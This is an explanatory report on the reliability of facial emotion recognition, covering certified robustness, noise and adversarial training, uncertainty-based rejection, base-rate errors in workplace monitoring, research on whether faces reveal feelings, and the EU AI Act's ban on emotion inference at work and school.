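Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of the point that a share p of the bell curve lies below. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "happiness". From this sample, we can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst arrangement of errors, in which the 10% of noisy copies that get other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the picture. An attacker moving the picture straight towards that boundary must move it 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, before half the noisy copies cross it. With any other arrangement, the attacker would have to move the picture further.

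A radius of 0.32 allows a change of about 82 steps to one channel of a single pixel, but only a fifth of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image. Covering every change of up to 4/255 per value would take a radius of about 6.1. Noise with σ = 0.25 would give a radius of only about 0.95, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label. Reaching 6.1 would require noise with a standard deviation 1.6 times the full brightness range, which would hide the face.

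The guarantee is of little use against colour casts. The white-balance error in the section on colour raised the red value of a skin pixel by 36 steps and lowered the blue by 22. Across a face that fills a quarter of the picture, this change has an ℓ2 length of about 18.5, nearly 60 times the certified radius. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct.

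### Training for the average case

Smoothing works better if the network has practised on noisy pictures. Such practice is also a cheap defence in its own right when errors arise by chance. It replaces the attacker's maximum with an average over random perturbations:

min over θ of Σ [ average over random δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of training on 229 networks. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For images the network originally labelled correctly, the noise columns show how often the label stayed correct after random changes of up to 0.03 (about eight steps) or 0.12 (about 31 steps). CVaR training concentrates on the random changes with the highest losses. AT-PR uses PGD to look for whole regions of errors around an image.

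| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

Training with noise gave no protection against AutoAttack, whereas adversarial training helped against both attacks and noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random errors.

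Their noise scores exclude images that a network misclassifies without noise, which favours adversarial training. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the network labels correctly under noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this share is 93.3% for training with uniform noise and 83.5% for PGD training. At 0.12, it is 66.4% for uniform noise and 79.5% for PGD. But a network trained on Gaussian noise reached about 92.8% at the lower level, well above PGD training, and matched it at the higher level with about 79.6%. Noise training therefore looks like the better choice for a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker.

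PGD training also overfits. Under a PGD attack, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. This gap fell to 16 points with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked image.

### Varied pictures or more pictures

Random pixel noise does not imitate changes in light and colour. To prepare a system for these changes, a developer can add altered copies of the training images, or start from a network already trained on a very large collection of images.

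Augmentation works well when the developer knows which image changes to expect, as in Afifi and Brown's white-balance tests, but its benefits can be narrow. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) further trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures, half of which were overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks then handled patterns of a different shape but not patterns in new colours.

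To measure the effect of large collections, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The test changes included noise, overlaid patterns, artistic styles and the ImageNet-C corruptions. None of them involved a search using the model's gradients. The attack success rate, here the share of correctly labelled images that became wrong, followed a rough trend:

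success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives a rate of about 37% for a million images and 27% for a billion, so a thousandfold increase in data lowers the rate by less than ten points. Some of that drop may come from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by 13.4 points.

The choice of training images matters as well. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's training images, though the models' training methods also differ. Six people who labelled pictures with overlaid patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, while several of the models became much less accurate.

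For ordinary shifts, the two remedies work together when a developer starts from a large pretrained model and trains it further on altered copies of images, as Liu and colleagues did to make the embeddings of foundation models more stable. Pretraining is a poor defence against an attacker, however, since the gradient attack by Yu and colleagues also worked well on a pretrained DINOv2 encoder.

Augmentation needs extra care when training emotion recognisers. If a simulated side light makes a neutral face look sad to most people, an augmented copy that keeps the label "neutral" teaches the network the wrong answer. The transfer attack in *SRED* showed that training a network to attend to parts of the face is not enough to protect it from attackers.

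### Why confidence stays high

If a system can't label a degraded picture reliably, it could at least detect this and give no answer. The obvious signal is low confidence, meaning a low softmax probability for the top label, but softmax doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is. Its probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed labels, even if the picture shows something not on the list, such as a coffee cup.

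A classifier can even become more confident when a picture is unfamiliar. If a brighter lamp doubles every pixel value, a linear classifier with no added constants doubles every logit. Two labels with logits of 1 and 0 have probabilities of 73% and 27%. After doubling, the logits are 2 and 0 and the probabilities are 88% and 12%, although the brighter picture contains no more information about the expression.

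In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) measured the problem in emotion recognition by training a DINOv2 model on FERPlus, the collection of greyscale faces with ten votes each, and then corrupting the test pictures. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8%, and the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.269. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 88%.

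One repair is to divide all the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 would bring the 88% in the linear example back to 73%. At the highest severity, the method reduced the calibration error to 0.151. But one temperature can't suit both a clear picture and a badly degraded one.

### Ambiguous faces and unfamiliar pictures

Low confidence in emotion recognition also has two causes. People may disagree about the expression even when the face is sharp and well lit, and a useful answer then is "six of ten people would probably say fear, and four surprise". The system should give no label when the picture is too degraded for the model to classify reliably.

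Inoshita and Ueno try to separate the two with five DINOv2 models, trained on the same faces but with different random starts and a different order of images. Their method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one label has 100% and largest when all the labels are equally likely. The method computes three numbers for each face:

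total uncertainty = entropy of the five models' average probabilities

ambiguity = average of the five models' separate entropies

model disagreement = total uncertainty − ambiguity

If all five models give "fear" and "surprise" 50% each, total uncertainty and ambiguity are both 0.69, and disagreement is 0. If three models are instead certain of "fear" and two are certain of "surprise", the average probabilities are 60% and 40%, so total uncertainty is 0.67. Each model alone has an entropy of 0, so all of the uncertainty is disagreement.

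The system then chooses one of three actions:

1. If disagreement is above a threshold, reject the picture or send it to a person.
2. Otherwise, if ambiguity is above a second threshold, report the expression as ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, return the most likely label.

The ambiguity score tracked human disagreement. Its rank correlation with the share of annotators who chose something other than the most popular label was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two put all 3,563 test faces in the same order. A single model trained on the full vote counts did about as well, at 0.67. The model disagreement score also correlated with human disagreement, at 0.59, so it did not measure only how unfamiliar a picture was.

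### What a detection score of 0.699 means

To test the other half of the method, Inoshita and Ueno altered the test faces with 11 corruptions at five levels of severity. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted picture has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. For five main corruptions (noise, blur, brightness, pixelation and a covered centre), the disagreement score's AUROC averaged 0.699 at the highest severity, compared with 0.663 for one model's confidence.

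Even with the worst damage, a clean picture gets the higher score in three of ten pairs. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 70% of the corrupted pictures also rejects about 42% of the clean ones. A stricter threshold that rejects only 10% of the clean pictures rejects about 29% of the corrupted ones. If 100 of 1,000 faces were badly corrupted, this stricter threshold would reject 90 clean pictures and 29 corrupted ones, and accept the other 71 corrupted ones.

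The disagreement score's average AUROC across all 11 corruptions was 0.588, and lighting changes were among the hardest to detect. For brightness, the score was no better than a single model's confidence (the difference of 0.002 was not significant). For contrast, its AUROC was 0.531, close to guessing. A developer worried about dim rooms would probably do better to measure the brightness and contrast of the face directly and reject pictures outside the range in which the recogniser has passed tests.

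The three-way choice also worked less well than the headline result suggests. With the threshold set to reject 70% of corrupted pictures, the system kept 18.0% of ambiguous clean faces, compared with 9.8% for a system based on one model's confidence. That is 1.8 times as many, but rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30%. This is probably because the five models also disagree on ambiguous faces, so the first threshold removes most of them before the second one applies.

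The score also barely distinguished FERPlus from RAF-DB, a different collection of faces, which Inoshita and Ueno converted to greyscale. The AUROC was only 0.538, even though accuracy was about 71% on RAF-DB, compared with 85.7% on FERPlus. They regard the low AUROC as desirable, because RAF-DB differs from FERPlus less than heavily corrupted pictures do. Annotators may have used the labels differently, which would explain some of the lost accuracy, but a user would still want to know about a drop of nearly 15 points. The score did better on 176 pictures without a face, with an AUROC of 0.754.

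A single model's confidence worked slightly better than disagreement among the five models for reducing errors by answering fewer questions, and it needed a fifth of the computation. Running all five is worthwhile only if someone will treat an ambiguous face differently from a bad picture.

All these tests used accidental damage. An attacker could craft a perturbation that pushes all five models towards the same wrong label, which would keep disagreement low and get the picture past the first threshold. The models share a pretrained starting point and training faces, so a perturbation made for one would probably affect the others. Measuring this risk would require an attack that targets both the label and the disagreement score at once.

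## What unstable emotion labels mean for the people judged

When a recogniser does give a label, someone may act on it. A recruiter may turn down an applicant labelled "contemptuous", or a supervisor may question an employee labelled "angry". Neither can easily tell whether the label came from the person's face or from the lighting.

*Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (Association for Psychological Science, 2019) described companies experimenting with software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. *SRED* was about drivers, and the study by Ashwin and colleagues about education. For customer service, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) modelled emotions from written messages instead of faces. Psychologists also use face-reading software in experiments, such as studies of whether expressions spread between two people on a video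 call.

### Attackers and bad light

Even in hiring, bad lighting probably causes more wrong emotion labels than deliberate attacks do. To fool a recogniser with a crafted pattern, someone usually has to alter the picture after the camera records it and before the software reads it. A job applicant who uploads a recorded interview can do this and has a motive, but without access to the employer's software, the applicant can't be sure that the pattern will change the label or that the new label will be better. Many applicants, however, will be badly lit because they sit with a window behind them or a lamp to one side.

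In a car, the camera sends its pictures straight to the software, so an attacker would have to tamper with the electronics to alter them. A driver who dislikes the system could more easily cover the lens. But low sun, tunnels and street lamps constantly change the light on the driver's face.

Call-centre staff usually work on their employer's computers, so they have little chance to alter the video, whereas customers on a video call could run a privacy filter on their own device. Staff may also sit at the same desk every day, so a badly placed lamp affects the same person on every shift. Similarly, if pupils keep the same seats in a classroom, those beside the window repeatedly get strong light from one side.

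### When anger is rare

Suppose a call centre records 1,000 short clips of one employee, and 20 of them show anger. Software with a sensitivity of 90% correctly flags 90% of the angry clips, which is 18. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 clips, which is 49. If poor light lowers the specificity to 90%, the number of wrong flags doubles to 98.

| Clips | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
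|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 show anger, good light | 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 of 1,000 show anger, poor light | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 500 of 1,000 show anger, good light | 95% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The last row shows why a test with equal numbers of angry and other clips can mislead. The software is as good as in the first row, but anger is so common that nearly every flag is right. A buyer who sees only the 95% might expect the same in a workplace, where people rarely look angry.

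The example also assumes that poor light doesn't change the sensitivity. If poor light also hid some angry expressions, fewer of the flags would be correct.

The problem gets worse when a manager compares employees. Someone who looks angry in 20 of 1,000 clips under good light gets 67 flags, while a colleague who never looks angry but sits in bad light gets 100. A manager who ranks the two by their flags would pick out the wrong person. Checking a few clips might not reveal the mistake if the manager assumes the software detected something subtle. The same arithmetic applies if specificity differs by skin tone.

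A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more anger. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 60%, for example, the software would flag 12 clips correctly and about ten wrongly, and it would miss eight. Whether this is better depends on how the flags are used. It might be reasonable if a person reviews each flagged clip, but nearly half the flags would still be wrong.

### Why more frames may not help

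When the software analyses video, it can average its scores over many frames. This reduces errors that differ from frame to frame, such as those from sensor noise, but not errors that all the frames share.

Suppose a face should get an anger score of 0.40, and the system flags any score above 0.50. A lamp adds 0.15 in every frame, and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.20:

score in one frame = 0.40 + 0.15 + noise

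If the noise in each frame is independent, averaging n frames divides its standard deviation by √n. With 100 frames it falls from 0.20 to 0.02, but the average score is still centred on 0.55.

From a single frame, the system would wrongly flag this face about 60% of the time. From the average of 100 frames, it would do so more than 99% of the time. Averaging has removed the noise that sometimes pushed the score back below the threshold. Without the lamp, averaging would have worked very well, cutting the rate of wrong flags from about 31% to almost zero. (Noise in neighbouring frames is often similar, so real systems gain less from averaging than this.)

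Facial features and make-up can also cause the shared error, as light can. For *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues filmed 158 Korean adults watching emotional videos and analysed their faces with iMotions, a commercial program. It scored 30 frames a second, and the researchers averaged the scores over each video. They excluded seven people whose average scores for muscle movements were abnormally high. When they checked the recordings, they found that eyebrow shape or make-up could look like raised inner brows, which the software scored as sadness. It could also score naturally large eyes as fear and the resting shape of someone's lips as disgust.

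A person's eyebrows have the same shape in every frame, so a longer recording would not have corrected the scores. The researchers could leave these people out of the study, but an employer that monitors its whole staff might never check the scores for this error.

A better remedy is to compare each person with their own neutral face. If a lamp adds 0.15 to the scores for both the neutral picture and the new one, subtracting the neutral score removes the lamp's effect. But both pictures have to be taken under the same lighting, and someone has to know that the person's face was neutral in the first one.

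### Steady labels and real feelings

So far, this report has counted a label as correct if it matches the expression that observers see. An employer or a teacher more often wants to know what the person feels. A label that stays the same when the light or a few pixels change is stable, but it is valid for this purpose only if it matches that feeling.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that each of six emotions has its own facial signal, such as a scowl for anger. They looked for reliability (angry people usually scowl) and specificity (people seldom scowl when they aren't angry), and asked whether the findings held across situations and cultures.

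They found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough to infer an emotion from the face alone. In one pair of studies, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced the kind of smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the eyes. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with someone. Most studies didn't report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion, so there was little evidence on how specific each expression is to its emotion.

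The review also found that people asked to pose an emotion match the expected facial expression more closely than people who feel it. A recogniser can therefore do well on posed pictures but be unreliable on spontaneous behaviour. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the technology detects facial movements, and that using it to decide what people feel is premature.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies to measure how reliably emotions occur with their expected expressions. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time on average, or 23% when partial expressions were counted too. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30.

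In the call-centre example, suppose the employee is angry in 20 of 1,000 clips and scowls in 23% of those, or four to five clips. If the employee also scowls in 5% of the other clips, perhaps from concentration or bright light, that adds 49 clips. Only about 9% of the scowls then come from anger, so even if software detected every scowl and labelled it as anger, most of those labels would be wrong. The 5% is invented and the 23% is an average over six emotions, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

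### The case for reading faces

Defenders of basic-emotion theory, which holds that a small set of emotions evolved with their own signals, interpret the same numbers differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that the association found by Durán and Fernández-Dols is substantial. It is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the combined effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

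Both sides can be right because they use different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are related, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation (0.30² = 0.09), which leaves a lot of room for error about any one person. The existence of a relationship matters more for a theory of emotion, while the room for error matters more for a decision about an employee or applicant.

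*Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal as the review by Barrett and colleagues, raises a different objection, that the six emotions are too crude a test because people show dozens of kinds of emotion through blends of expressions, posture and voice. If so, we can learn little from a weak link between anger and scowling about how much faces reveal in general. Bownds (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, shares the abstract of a study by Cowen and colleagues that used machine learning to look for such patterns in real-world behaviour. A link between an expression and a type of event, such as a wedding, is useful evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show what a particular guest felt.

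In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) tested the richer approach with 22 positive emotions. They filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing events from their own lives, and each person chose the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. Seventeen of the emotions were associated with at least one facial movement. Smiling was more common than usual for eight of them, including amusement, but not for others such as hope. The other five emotions, including awe and admiration, were linked to none.

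This supports the claim that faces carry more information than the six standard expressions, but the effects were small. For example, raised chins appeared in 74% of the clips about determination, only 4% more than in clips across all the emotions. A raised chin is therefore very weak evidence that someone feels determined.

The researchers also compared their software, FaceReader, with a trained human coder. Only 10 of its 25 facial movements reached their standard for agreement, an F1 of 0.65. The lowered brow, a central part of the standard angry face, was not among the ten, although people describing happy memories may seldom lower their brows. With only one human coder, some disagreements may have been that person's mistakes. Manokara and colleagues also note that such software can mistake shadows for muscle movements.

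### When the software agrees with people and still misses the feeling

Choi and colleagues separated the two problems unusually well. The software's scores for joy agreed closely with those of a human rater (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while agreement for the other expressions was in the 0.70s. They then compared the facial scores with what 148 of the participants said they had felt.

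The correlation was 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety. For sadness it was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Participants rated their sadness during the sad videos at about 7.3 out of 9, but their median score for negative expressions was 0.18 on the study's logarithmic scale, close to the 0.17 for neutral videos. Better lighting would not have helped much, because there was little on their faces to detect.

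Women also scored higher than men for positive expressions during the joyful videos, although both groups reported similar amounts of joy. Someone comparing employees by these scores could conclude that the men enjoyed their work less.

These correlations compare different people, so they may understate how well a face tracks one person's changing mood. The participants also watched the videos alone, which may have made them less expressive. Self-reports are imperfect too, as Barrett and colleagues point out, because people may misjudge their own feelings or lack the words for them. No existing independent measure of emotion could resolve every mismatch between a person's expression and their self-report.

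Other results vary with the setting. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* found that facial scores predicted what viewers of video commercials reported. But in *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, 40 people's happiness scores barely correlated (−0.08) with how pleasant they found what they were looking at. Commercials often try to make people laugh, which could explain some of the difference.

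Training on observers' labels may add to the gap. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on such labels against people's reports of their own emotions. Agreement (concordance correlation coefficient) was about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and near zero for how activated the person felt. Agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the topic was personally significant to the speaker. A model might therefore judge pleasantness reasonably well when someone describes a bereavement but badly during a routine call about a bill.

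Some researchers avoid the problem by claiming less. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* uses facial software to measure changes in people's faces, and says that these need not match their feelings. An employer could also say only that an employee frowned, but would then have to explain why frowning matters.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes facial expressions, posture and typing style. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that only observing an apparent expression falls outside this definition. Software that detects a smile would probably not count unless it also reported that the person was happy.

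Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, gives the imbalance of power as the main reason, since workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. Recital 44 of the Act also gives scientific reasons, listing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of these systems. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three criteria.

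A call centre that infers its agents' emotions from their faces would therefore break the law unless an exception applied. The ban would not cover doing the same to customers, but the system would count as high-risk, as FPF explains. An employer that scored job applicants' faces would also risk breaching the ban, because the article refers to the workplace in general, not only to current employees.

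The ban applies less clearly to driver monitoring. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that physical states such as fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a system that only detects a sleepy lorry driver is outside the ban. A system that detects anger infers an emotion, so it would need the safety exception if the driver is at work.

In schools, the ban can apply even if the software never identifies the pupil. According to *Teaching without emotions*, it is enough for the system to categorise a person using data from their face, voice or gaze. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from text alone, so it would not apply to the customer-service messages mentioned earlier.

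Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. FPF reads it as excluding intentions, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions. Marassi (2025) points out in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that these guidelines are not binding.

### Dates and robustness duties

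The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed some of the Act's other duties. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to notify people exposed to emotion recognition, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

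For 16 months, a shop that uses software to read its customers' emotions has to tell them so, but the Act's robustness requirements for the software do not yet apply. Customers who see the notice can leave or cover their faces, but they can't learn from it whether the lighting at the till makes the software label people as angry.

Those requirements are in Article 15. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which could include bad light. They must also resist attempts to manipulate them, including adversarial examples, which developers should address where appropriate. The article doesn't specify how large a pixel change or what range of lighting a system must withstand, or how accurate it must be, so much will depend on which tests developers choose.

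Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. For an emotion recogniser, that figure depends on what the developer counts as the right answer. A system could agree with annotators on 90% of faces, label each face the same way in any lighting, and still be wrong about what many of those people felt.
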